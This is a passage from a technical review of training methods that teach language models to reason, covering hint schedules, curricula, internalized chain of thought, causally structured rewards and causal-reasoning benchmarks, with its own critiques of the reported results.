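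AdaBack and R3 performed similarly on these datasets. When both started from untrained 3B models, R3 scored higher on GSM8K (74.2% to 73.3%) and AdaBack scored higher on the harder DeepScaleR (10.6% to 9.6%). Amani and colleagues point out that GSM8K solutions split neatly at line breaks, which suits R3. They also cite theoretical work in which a curriculum helps mainly when easy cases are rare. That would explain why withdrawing help in order made a large difference on the bit puzzle but little difference on school arithmetic.

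### Hints for problems the model fails

A partial solution determines the method the model follows as well as where it starts. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting the model on rails, and gives hints in the prompt instead. The hints come in three tiers: the concept or formula the problem needs, a plan, and a concrete calculation. For simplifying 16/64, the hints might be that a fraction keeps its value if you divide top and bottom by the same number, that you should look for the largest number that divides both, and that 64 is 4 × 16. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the hints from known solutions.

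Scaf-GRPO gives the model no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures have trivial causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, and disappear with practice. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, it gives the model the hints one at a time, from most abstract to most concrete, and stops as soon as the model finds a correct solution. That solution replaces one of the failures in the group. In a group of eight, the correct solution would get an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven remaining failures would get about −0.38 each.

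Under this schedule, the model stops receiving hints for a problem once it can solve that problem alone, rather than at a fixed point in training. In the main experiment, hints were used for only 17.4% of the samples.

On seven mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.2% after ordinary GRPO and 50.9% after Scaf-GRPO. Three quarters of that gain came from the three smallest tests, which are two years of the AIME (a competition for American school students) and one set from the related AMC. These tests have 100 problems in total, and the model solved ten more of them after Scaf-GRPO than after ordinary GRPO. On the four larger tests, the average gain was 2.5 points. Four other models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points on average over all seven tests, so the benefit seems real but is probably smaller than 5.7 points.

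Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a training problem went from needing a hint to needing none. Over the first 300 updates, this happened 2,670 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while ordinary GRPO turned a failure into a success 1,123 times. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 483 with hints and 434 with ordinary GRPO, so the hints helped that model learn to solve few extra problems.

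Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, ask which parts of a solution are worth revealing to the student model. A stronger model splits the worked solution into pieces and rates each for how unobvious it is, how hard it is to derive, and how much of the later reasoning depends on it. The student gets the highest-rated pieces, and more of them for problems it rarely solves. Each time it has practised a problem a set number of times, it loses the least valuable remaining piece, whether or not it has learned anything. If it starts with four pieces and loses one after every five practice rounds, it works without hints from the 21st round on.

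The choice of pieces made a large difference. With the highest-rated pieces, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% on six mathematics tests, up from 55.5% before this training. The average was 58.7% with randomly chosen pieces, 60.4% with the first quarter of the solution, and only 56.5% with the first half. The opening lines of a solution are often routine, so revealing them can take away practice without helping the model with the hard part. This may be a weakness of every method that reveals a solution from the beginning, including R3 and AdaBack.

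### Help written by a teacher model

In the experiments so far, researchers decide in advance what form the help takes and when it changes. Zhang and colleagues leave most of these decisions to a teacher model, GPT-5.5, which monitors the student's training. The teacher writes strategies for a whole class of tasks and, in mathematics, also sets how much of each worked solution the student sees.

Every ten updates, the teacher looks at the student's success rates and reads some of its attempts. In one case, the student had to place two objects in a simulated household but often placed only one, so the teacher added a strategy for finding and placing the second. Before a new strategy goes into use, the student tries reserved practice tasks with the new strategy, with the old one and with none. At most half of the groups in a class ever see a strategy. The teacher is also instructed to start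 withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it.

The largest gain was in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the student's unaided success rate reached 93.9%, compared with 86.7% for a group-based algorithm without help. In question answering with a search tool, exact matches rose from 42.1% to 46.1%. The student had trained on only two of the seven question sets but gained about as much on the other five, so it had not just learned answers or patterns specific to those two sets.

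The gains in mathematics were smaller. One student reached 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for GRPO and 70.0% for SAGE, an earlier method with hand-designed hint levels. Another reached 62.4%, 1.3 points above QuestA, which reveals half of each solution at first and a quarter later. That student needed 350 updates, not counting the teacher's work, while QuestA needed 1,100. Automatic help therefore matched or slightly beat help designed by people.

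### Whether the help has to fade

Fang and colleagues directly tested the effect of withdrawing hints. The model averaged 60.8% when it kept its hints throughout training, 1.8 points lower than the 62.6% it averaged when they were withdrawn. Even with permanent hints, it finished 5.3 points above its starting score, though some of that improvement would presumably have come from reinforcement learning without any hints.

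In ALFWorld, when the student saw a strategy in every attempt throughout training, its unaided success rate fell below that of training without help. With a fixed set of skills from an earlier method, it was 8.1 points below that baseline. Skipping the trial runs for new strategies had a similar effect, with a success rate of 79.8%. Poor or outdated help can evidently be worse than none, probably because the student learns to rely on instructions that are missing in the test.

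Help can also come too early. In *Scaf-GRPO*, giving hints from the first update lowered the average score by 9.2%, to about 46.2%, only a point higher than training without hints. Starting the hints anywhere between 10% and 40% of the way through training gave averages between 49.5% and 50.9%, so the exact delay mattered little. Giving all of a hint at once instead of in small portions lowered the average by about three points.

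Together with the results for R3, these tests suggest that the model needs regular practice without help, and that withdrawing help gradually is only one way to provide it. R3's mixture includes unaided attempts from the start, AdaBack adds them at random, and in ALFWorld at least half of the groups work without a strategy. None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of unaided practice from the effect of gradual withdrawal. That would require comparing two versions that contain the same number of unaided attempts and differ only in their order.

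### Fading out easy problems

A trainer without worked solutions can still order the problems. Parashar et al. sort them into four levels, from trivial to hard, and change the mix as training proceeds. The levels rank problems by difficulty, whereas a curriculum in causal order would rank them by which skills depend on which.

One of their schedules gives level *k*, counting from 1 to K, the weight

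exp(−(xₜ − (k − 1))² / 2σ²), with xₜ = (t/T)^β · (K − 1)

where *t* is the current update and *T* the last one. The point xₜ moves from the trivial level to the hard one. A smaller β moves it on sooner, and a smaller σ concentrates training on the nearest level. With both at 0.5, a quarter of the way through, nearly all the problems come from the two middle levels in equal parts. Halfway through, 77% are medium and 17% hard. A second schedule, based on a cosine, changes more slowly. It begins with half trivial problems and no hard ones, has equal shares at the midpoint and ends with half hard problems and no trivial ones.

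The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard problems from three tasks. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares throughout | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
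| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Moving point, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Moving point, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Moving point, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The easier problems clearly help, since a model trained only on hard Blocksworld problems solved none at any level, presumably because it never earned a reward. But the best schedule for Blocksworld helped little on Countdown, and the best one for Countdown did badly on Blocksworld. Parashar et al. report the best of the three settings for each task in their main comparison, which favours their method over the fixed schedules. Elsewhere the paper gives 21.1% for equal shares on Blocksworld, so a gap of about five points on that task may not mean much.

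Parashar et al. attribute the failure of the cosine schedule on Blocksworld to too many trivial problems, which reward short answers that skip real reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because with equal shares a quarter of the problems stay trivial to the end, and the model still solved 26.3% of the hard ones. Starting with mostly trivial problems seems a more likely cause than keeping some throughout. If so, these results support mixing in harder problems early more than removing the easy ones later.

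### Withdrawing the written reasoning

In all these experiments, the model keeps writing its traces after the trainer withdraws outside help, but *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) withdraws the traces themselves. Its method, stepwise internalization, uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The model first learns to write complete worked solutions. The trainers then delete the beginning of each solution, train the model on what remains, and repeat until only the question and the answer are left. For 16/64, they might first drop the line that writes 64 as 4 × 16, then the line that divides both numbers by 16, and keep only 1/4.

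Moving from one stage to the next can disrupt training here too, as it did in R3. To reduce the disruption, Deng and colleagues sometimes delete a few more tokens than the schedule requires, which gives the model some early training on the next stage.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved just over half of the GSM8K problems without writing out steps. So the written steps taught the models something that the answers alone did not, and the models kept part of it after the steps were removed. The models also answer faster because they write much less.

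It is uncertain how far this can go. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it writes the next token. Each written step gives it another pass through those layers. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the 2026 study in which models learn to look progressively further ahead in a proof, also reports a limit. If there is such a limit in general, models will still have to write out at least part of a long chain of reasoning.

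For someone who oversees the model, the lost text matters more than the saved time. A person who reads only 1/4 can't tell whether the model divided by 16 or cancelled the sixes. Without written steps, no one can check the reasoning for validity, score it with a process reward, or edit a line to see whether the answer changes. They can only test the model on new problems such as 12/24 or study its internal computation.

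A partly shortened trace may be misleading. Training removes steps from the beginning of the trace, so the remaining lines depend on steps that the model no longer writes. Each remaining line could be correct even if the mistake is in the missing part. Internalization is therefore evidence that a model can compute intermediate results without writing them, and a reason to be cautious about treating short traces as complete.

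### New ability or more reliable ability

A model that scores better after training may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now regularly solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

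Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training with answer rewards. The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mainly makes a model's existing solutions more probable, and may even cause it to lose some.

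A made-up example with two problems shows how that can happen. Before training, the model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts, so pass@1 is 2% and pass@256 is 99%. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0 on the second. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

Amani and colleagues dispute the conclusion. On GSM8K, their small model did better with AdaBack than with ordinary reinforcement learning, especially at large *k*. They take this as a sign that AdaBack adds new solutions. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, training with puzzle pieces also beat both the untrained model and ordinary reinforcement learning at every *k*, but the gap narrowed as *k* grew. This is closer to what we would expect if the training mostly made the model more reliable. Fang and colleagues also left out problems that the model never solved in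 its initial attempts, which suggests the same explanation.

Neither result really contradicts Yue and colleagues, who studied training in which the only outside information is the reward. They accept that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger model's traces. Partial solutions and hints also bring in outside information, so it would be unsurprising if they also gave a model some new abilities.

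Ordering problems by difficulty is a better test, because it supplies no solutions. Parashar et al. report that models trained with their schedules beat the untrained versions even at higher *k*. They also compared a Qwen model trained on MATH using their cosine schedule with one trained by plain GRPO. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the cosine schedule raised pass@1 from 7.3% to 10.0% and pass@32 from 33.3% to 40.0%. On the AIME, it raised pass@32 from 10.0% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen abilities a model already has, though 32 attempts are too few to settle the matter.

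A larger *k* wouldn't settle it either, because pass@k also counts lucky guesses and invalid traces. In the bit puzzle, 256 random answers include a correct one only 0.4% of the time, but 65,536 include one 63% of the time. By that standard, a model that writes random bits already has most of the ability, and learning the rule only makes it more reliable, which seems wrong. For practical purposes, going from one success in 65,536 attempts to regular success is a new ability, and the bit puzzle is the clearest case of staged help producing one. The mathematics tests are less clear evidence because the untrained models already solve many of the problems some of the time. Amani and colleagues also note that in 2024 Havrilla and colleagues tried moving the starting point back and gained almost nothing.

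## Curricula and rewards built on causal structure

The schedules described so far order training by difficulty or by how much help the model gets. CausalOPD, an August 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, orders it by how the parts of an argument depend on each other. It corrects errors in evidence first, then mechanism, then conclusion, because identifying the right mechanism in a diagnosis requires correct evidence, and justifying a conclusion requires the right mechanism.

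The method is a form of distillation, in which a larger model helps train a smaller one. The student, Qwen3-8B, is small enough for an organization to run on its own computers. The teacher, Qwen3.7-max, is more than ten times larger and also gets the correct conclusion and a collection of written rules about the domain, neither of which the student has. The teacher drafts reasoning traces, checks them against the rules and revises them until every step passes. The student first imitates these traces, then learns from its own mistakes.

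### One diagnosis, from first attempt to reward

One of the three test domains is fault diagnosis in air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and circulate air in large buildings. In an invented example, some rooms are too warm. The unit is in economizer mode, which means it cools the building with outdoor air while its heating and cooling coils are off. The air is 13°C where outdoor air mixes with air returning from the rooms, and 18°C where it leaves the unit.

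Every step the student writes has to state its stage, the observations it uses, the rule it applies and the decision it reaches. In shortened form, the trace might be:

| Step | Stage | Student's claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence | The unit is in economizer mode and both coils should be off | Verified |
| 2 | Evidence | The air warms by five degrees inside the unit, which is normal in this mode | Violated |
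| 3 | Mechanism | The unit itself works, so too little air must be reaching the rooms | Discarded |
| 4 | Conclusion | The fan is failing | Discarded |

The teacher marks a step as verified if the applicable rules support it, violated if it contradicts one of them, and unresolved if the rules conflict or if the rules or data are insufficient. Step 2 is the first wrong step because it contradicts a published engineering rule. In economizer mode, the air leaving the unit should be no warmer than the mixed air, according to ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers (*Addendum u to Guideline 36-2018*, 2021). Steps 3 and 4 follow fairly sensibly from Step 2, so correcting them separately would miss the source of the error.

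The method keeps step 1 and lets the student continue from there, with a note that identifies the broken rule and the relevant readings but doesn't reveal the answer. The student first imitates repairs that the teacher has written and checked. It then writes its own, and reinforcement learning scores each attempt with

R = R_rep + λ₁ · R_nv + λ₂ · R_out + λ₃ · R_comp

R_rep rewards an acceptable repair of the wrong step, R_out rewards a good conclusion, and R_comp rewards a trace with no missing stages. R_nv averages the verdicts on the new steps, counting a verified step as +1, a violated one as −1 and an unresolved one as 0. The λs are weights.

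In a good repair, the student would reason that warming by five degrees is abnormal in this mode, that hot water must still be reaching the heating coil, and that the heating valve is leaking. If the teacher verifies all three steps, R_nv is 1. If the student also claims that the air filter is clean, but the records don't mention the filter, that step is unresolved and R_nv drops to 0.75. If the records instead showed a dirty filter, R_nv would be 0.5.

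Unresolved steps also limit which traces the method can use. If step 1 had been unresolved, the method could not have used any of the trace for this training, even though step 2 is clearly wrong. The method also excludes any trace that reaches a wrong conclusion without a detected violation, because the rules must have missed an error.

Training initially concentrates on traces whose first error concerns the evidence. It moves on to errors of mechanism once such traces are rare enough on a separate set of cases. At every move, errors from earlier stages must stay within a set tolerance, and the share of unresolved steps must stay below a limit. Without that limit, the student could seem to improve by writing steps that the rules can't judge. Some repairs from earlier stages stay in the training mix, in decreasing numbers, to prevent forgetting. The student also writes new traces in every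 round so that training targets the errors it currently makes.

### Results in three domains

The other two domains are diagnosing respiratory illness and making legal judgments on insider trading. Each domain has its own student and rules. The main measure, path correctness, is the share of traces in which every step is verified, so a single unresolved step makes the whole trace count as a failure. The table gives averages over the three domains.

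| Model and training | Path correctness | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 26.3% | 37.6% |
| Imitation of the teacher's traces | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Outcome rewards | 48.1% | 70.5% |
| Sequence-level distillation | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| Process rewards on whole responses | 64.4% | 77.1% |
| CausalOPD | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.7-max (the teacher) without rules or answers | 67.8% | 79.7% |
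| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 87.3% |

In sequence-level distillation, the teacher corrects the student's traces and the student trains on the complete corrected versions. With this method, 15.7% of correct conclusions came with a confirmed violation somewhere in the trace, versus 4.4% under CausalOPD. The gap between right answers and sound traces was largest with outcome rewards, at 22 points, compared with 5 for CausalOPD.

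The student did best on air-handling units, where its path correctness was 93.8%, and worst on respiratory illness, where it was 74.0%. Its lead over Claude mainly shows the value of specialization, since Claude was not trained on these tasks. Even so, Claude reached the correct conclusion more often than the student in the clinical and legal cases.

The training cases for air-handling units come from simulated records that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) published for one type of unit. Zhang and colleagues also tested the student on two unfamiliar systems. The data for one came from an experiment that ran two identical units side by side, one healthy and one with deliberate faults. CausalOPD beat imitation by 34.6 points on these two systems, so the student had learned more than patterns specific to one type of unit.

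Training rewards verified steps and the test counts them, which could inflate the results. But the test compares traces with reference chains built separately from the training rules. Three people who didn't know which method produced each trace also agreed with the automatic verdicts about 91% to 92% of the time and ranked the methods in the same order. This is good evidence that the written traces became more valid, but not that they are faithful.

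### How much the order of stages matters

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the loss in path correctness.

| Change to the method | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Start from teacher traces without checks and revision | 28.9 |
| Let the teacher judge steps without the written rules | 22.5 |
| Train on whole responses | 18.7 |
| Reverse the order of the stages | 16.4 |
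| Keep using the student's traces from the first round | 9.0 |
| Skip imitation of the teacher's repairs | 5.9 |
| Train all stages together | 4.0 |

The curriculum therefore adds much less than accurate supervision does. The right order gains only four points over no order. Zhang and colleagues still argue that the causal order matters, because reversing it lowers performance so much.

It seems at least as likely that a fixed order adds so little because errors are much more common at some stages than at others. When training on air-handling units began, 35% of the student's traces contained a detected violation. The first violation was at the evidence stage in 21% of all traces and at the conclusion stage in only about 4%. A curriculum that starts with conclusions therefore starts with the rarest errors and has little to train on. Training on all stages together probably begins mostly with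 evidence errors anyway, because they are the most common, and shifts to later stages as the student stops making them. A fairer test of the order would give every version the same number of usable errors at each stage.

The 18.7-point loss from training on whole responses also has more than one possible cause. Restarting from a random step recovered 41% of the benefit of restarting from the first wrong one, so shortening the task helps somewhat, but restarting at the right step helps more. The student that repairs an error also gets the note about the broken rule, which a student writing a whole response presumably doesn't. Part of the gain could come from this hint, much as in the experiments where help is withdrawn during training.

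### The need for written rules

The teacher correctly identified the first wrong step in 97% to 98% of the flawed traces that Zhang and colleagues checked. It was far more accurate than the scorers in "How reasoning steps are scored", but it knows the correct answer, has a rulebook and reads structured records instead of free text. Access to the rules isn't enough by itself. An untrained student given the same rules at test time reached only 41.2% path correctness.

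Few fields have rules as clear as those for air-handling units. NIST (2006), the US standards institute, derived a set of them from mass and energy balances, and checking them requires only readings that building control systems commonly record. Even these rules have gaps. For example, ASHRAE extended its check on warm supply air to economizer mode only in the 2021 addendum. With rules compiled from the earlier text, step 2 in the example might have been unresolved, in which case the method would have learned nothing from the trace. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their verification covers only curated knowledge, and they list weaker rulebooks and less structured domains as future work.

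The tests also leave out interventions and counterfactuals. The student learns to attribute warm air to a leaking valve, but it isn't tested on how far the temperature would fall if an engineer shut off the hot water, or whether the rooms would have been comfortable without the leak. The results come from a single team's preprint, so it is not yet known whether the large gains hold up when others build the rules and the reference chains.

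### When an easier task teaches the wrong decision

CausalOPD orders its stages by the structure of an argument and assumes that practice at one stage will help at the next. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2024) ask the more basic question of when an easier practice task has the same best decision as the real one. Their answer depends on hidden common causes.

The main example is a game in which an agent pushes a box to a goal. At every moment, a hidden variable makes the box yellow with probability 1/4 and blue with probability 3/4. The agent earns 10 points for pushing the box into the goal while it is yellow, loses 10 for doing so while it is blue, and loses 0.1 for every other move. It should therefore wait until the box is yellow before pushing it into the goal.

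Suppose a designer tries to simplify the game by painting the box yellow permanently. The hidden variable still determines the reward, but the colour no longer reveals it. Pushing the yellow box now earns

(1/4) · 10 + (3/4) · (−10) = −5

on average, so the agent learns never to push. The easier game has taught it the wrong decision. Seeing a yellow box is good news about the hidden variable, but making the box yellow changes nothing that matters. This is the difference between association and intervention in Pearl's hierarchy.

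Li and colleagues give a test for such mistakes. It requires a causal diagram of the task, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, but none of the actual probabilities. The designer adds a marker τ with an arrow to whatever the practice task changes. The change is safe for an action X if

τ ⊥ Y | X, S

where S is what the agent observes when it acts and Y stands for the rewards that the action can affect. In words, once we know what the agent sees and does, learning that the designer changed something must tell us nothing more about those rewards. Moving the box's starting position passes, because only its current position matters. Painting the box fails, because a push at a yellow box is worth 10 points if the colour is natural and −5 if it is paint. The test is cautious, and a change that fails it may still be harmless.

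Someone designing a medical curriculum could make the same mistake as in the painted box example. Suppose doctors order a scan mainly for patients who look seriously ill, and the records mention the scan but not the patient's appearance. If the designer simplifies the practice cases by giving every patient a scan, a student can no longer learn from them that a scan is a warning sign.

Training on one safe practice task can erase what an agent learned from another. In another of the paper's examples, an agent makes two decisions, and there is one safe practice task for each. After the first task, the agent earns 0.55 on average in the real task, where the best possible result works out to 0.95. The second task teaches it the other decision but overwrites the first, and its average drops to 0.50. Li and colleagues prove that a curriculum avoids this if each new task remains safe for every decision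 that earlier tasks taught, provided that what the agent observes always summarizes the relevant history. In the box game, for example, the designer can start the box next to the goal and then move it further back.

R3 moves its starting point back through a solution in the same way. The result gives some support to that method, because the model sees all the text written so far, and the best way to continue doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the guarantee covers only situations that can also arise in the real task, so it doesn't extend to a hint in the prompt or to CausalOPD's note about a broken rule, neither of which is present at test time.

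In experiments with the box game and a small maze, agents trained on curricula from four existing programs failed to learn the task. With the unsafe changes filtered out, agents trained on the same programs' curricula learned the task and did better than agents trained directly on it. Both environments are small and have known causal diagrams, and the experiments used no language models. Nobody has a causal diagram to check for most of the tasks that language models practise.

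### A reward for stability under noise

Some researchers apply the word "causal" to the reward instead of the curriculum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, want to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses, and they assume that a sound step will lead to the same answer when its context changes slightly. Their method divides the trace into episodes, each a coherent step. At the end of an episode, it takes the hidden state *u*, the list of *d* numbers from which the network computes its next output, and adds small random noise to produce several altered versions ũ. It then compares the answer probabilities *q* from the original state with the probabilities q̃ from each altered one:

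S_sta = average of exp(−‖q − q̃‖² / τ)

Here τ is a constant that controls how sharply the score falls as the answer probabilities shift. Suppose there are two possible answers and τ is 0.1. If noise shifts their probabilities from 95% and 5% to 85% and 15%, the score for that version is 0.82. If it shifts them from 60% and 40% to 20% and 80%, the score is 0.04.

This measures how stable the model's answer is under noise, not whether the step is valid. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it should score well because the model will probably answer 1/4 with or without noise. A sensible step might score worse if it leaves the answer less stable. Wang and colleagues call the altered states counterfactuals, but the problem never changes.

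Stability alone would also favour empty steps that have no effect on anything. To prevent this, the reward includes a second term, the average of ‖ũ‖² / ‖u‖², meant to penalize states that lose their content under noise. With the noise that the paper describes, this term can't do that job. The noise has standard deviation α‖u‖/√d in each of the *d* directions, so the average of ‖ũ‖² is

‖u‖² + d · α²‖u‖²/d = (1 + α²) · ‖u‖²

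The ratio is then about 1 + α², whatever the episode contains. Wang and colleagues still report that the term helps and that a weight of 0.9 works best, which is hard to explain from the formula.

The method also keeps an outcome reward. With it, three models averaged 2.2 to 3.5 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO, and 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than with the best competing method. These scores measure only whether answers are correct, not whether the traces are valid.

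### A reward for matching reference steps

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, built a benchmark called CRYSTAL for models that answer questions about images. Four models write reasoning steps for each question, a program merges steps with similar meanings, and a fifth model and a human annotator check the result. For training, Barrios and Jin used reference steps from the same process in what they call a Causal Process Reward:

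- 0.65 + 0.35 · F1 if the answer is correct
- 0.3 · 0.35 · F1 if it is wrong

F1 combines the share of the model's steps that match a reference step with the share of reference steps that the model covers. The credit for steps counts in full if the answer is correct and is multiplied by 0.3 if it is wrong. With an F1 of 0.6, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.86 and a wrong one 0.063. A correct guess with no matching steps still receives 0.65, while perfect steps with a wrong answer receive only 0.105.

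The training reward measures agreement with reference wording, so a valid solution that takes another route can lose credit, and an invalid step lowers the reward only slightly if the rest of the trace matches. The benchmark instead uses a program that estimates similarity of meaning. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, a human annotator rejected 16 of the 53 matches that this program accepted.

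The curriculum version first rewards only answers and format, then adds the step reward, starting with questions that need few steps. The additive reward gives separate credit for format, answer and steps. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Correct answers | Step agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.480 |
| Answer and format rewards | 44.3% | 0.429 |
| Additive reward | 44.9% | 0.426 |
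| Causal Process Reward | 41.4% | 0.633 |
| Causal Process Reward with curriculum | 47.5% | 0.633 |

Rewarding step agreement increased that agreement, and the curriculum then improved the answers without changing it. The comparison with the other two rewards is harder to interpret, because training with either of them broke down numerically by update 1,500, while the causal versions ran for 2,800 updates. Barrios and Jin also describe an extra technique for reconciling conflicting updates in the causal versions, which may have helped keep them stable.

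In a second model, InternVL3.5-4B, step agreement nearly doubled, from 0.432 to 0.833. But the share of matching steps that appeared in the reference order fell from 78% to 56%, and from 72% to 63% in the Qwen model. Barrios and Jin attribute this to longer traces, which give the steps more chances to be out of order. They also note that even their measure of order doesn't capture which steps causally depend on which.

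## Tests with questions about cause and effect

CausalOPD and the two "causal" rewards improved traces or answers, but their developers didn't test the trained models on questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Other researchers have trained models on such questions. They usually state every causal relationship in the problem and compute the correct answer with a program.

### One population, three questions

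In an invented population, half the people are health-conscious (Z = 1). They are more likely than the others to take a supplement (X = 1) and to avoid flu over the winter (Y = 1), so Z is a common cause of X and Y. Among people who take the supplement, 80% are health-conscious. Of those who take it, 80% of the health-conscious people and 40% of the others avoid flu.

How likely is someone who takes the supplement to avoid flu?

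P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72

What if a health service gave the supplement to everyone? A pill doesn't make anyone health-conscious, so Z keeps its share in the whole population:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.60

Both sums use 80% and 40%, but with different weights. The second sum is correct only if Z is the sole common cause.

The counterfactual question is about people who didn't take the supplement. How likely is it that they would have avoided flu if they had? If takers and non-takers are equally common, only 20% of the non-takers are health-conscious:

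P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.48

A typical mistake is to answer 0.72 to the second question instead of 0.60. If the question is only whether most people would avoid flu if everyone took the supplement, both numbers lead to "yes", so the wrong method earns the full outcome reward. It earns nothing if the answer must be the probability to two decimal places.

### From early benchmarks to recent models

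CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, contains yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A program generates each question from a small causal graph and presents it as a story. The model has to interpret the story, recognize the type of question, find the right formula and do the calculation. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports that GPT-4 answered 64% correctly and failed mostly on questions about interventions. Guessing would get about half right. In *CausalEval*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three open models of the time, which scored between 55% and 60% whether or not they wrote out their reasoning.

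Corr2Cause, from the same group as CLadder, tests whether a model can infer causes from statements about correlations. For example, suppose A and B are both correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables. Then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlated too. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did badly on this test, with an F1 of 0.29. F1 here combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims that the model accepts.

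Also in 2023, Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots". Their training text contains many statements of causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. A model that learns which of these statements go together can answer many causal questions correctly without being able to work out the effect of an intervention. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on questions about familiar facts, but a weaker reason when the question supplies the graph and the probabilities. A model given all the numbers about the supplement needs only multiplication and addition to get 0.60, and doesn't need to recall anything about supplements.

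Recent models do much better on some tests. Chang and Geng report that GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of 1,360 causal scenarios correctly, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. They then had GPT-5.2 retry its 50 errors. Feedback on the outcome alone fixed 24.5% of them, while a critique of the causal reasoning fixed 77.6%. The critique could, for example, point out an overlooked common cause. GPT-5.2 received critiques only on answers already known to be wrong, so they could not have turned correct answers into wrong ones.

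Chang and Geng think outcome rewards reinforce the tendency to answer causal questions with correlations. That can happen with the yes-or-no question about the supplement, but not with the one that asks for a number. Their experiments don't show whether it happens in language models, since they didn't train any.

Even a 2026 frontier model is often wrong on a harder test. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) asks what would happen in small programs with up to ten variables, and counts an answer as correct only if all the requested values are right. GPT-5.5 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly when the variables had meaningless names and 60.9% when they had medical ones. These results are compatible with GPT-5.2's because the two tests require very different amounts of calculation.

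### Yes-or-no labels on short causal chains

Vashishtha and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with 67 million parameters, from scratch, so it had seen no other text from which to recall causal facts. They wanted it to learn two rules, one of which was transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A training example might state that X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, ask whether X1 causes X3, and give the answer "yes". They trained the model only on the yes-or-no label, and it wrote no reasoning steps that could be scored.

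The training graphs were chains of three to six variables. The test graphs were different in specified ways:

- They had 7 to 15 variables.
- Their variable names had 8 to 10 characters instead of 1 to 3.
- They had branches.
- All the arrows in a chain pointed backwards.

A model trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forwards handled longer chains but failed on branches and on chains with some arrows reversed. When the training data also included chains with some arrows reversed at random, the model did well on all the new kinds of graph.

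The forward chains probably allow a shortcut. If the text lists the links in order, X causes Y exactly when the text mentions X first, so a model can answer every question without following the links. This shortcut also works on a chain of 15 variables, so length alone was a weak test of generalization here. The shortcut fails on "A causes B. C causes B.", where A comes before C but doesn't cause it. The mixed training set includes problems that the shortcut gets wrong, so the variety of the training problems mattered more here than their number.

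The second rule, d-separation, determines from a graph which variables are independent once others are known. In the supplement example, if the supplement had no effect of its own, knowing whether a person took it would not help predict flu once we knew whether that person was health-conscious. The small model also applied this rule to larger graphs, and did so more accurately than GPT-4.

To test whether the training helps with other wording, Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same kind of data. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about d-separation in another benchmark, CLEAR, rose from 30% to 70%. Since 30% is worse than random guessing, some of that gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 50%. On Corr2Cause, its F1 about doubled to 0.37, which was higher than GPT-4's but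 still low. The rules therefore carried over partly to new tasks, but much less completely than the small model's skill carried over to new graphs.

### Rewards for exact probabilities

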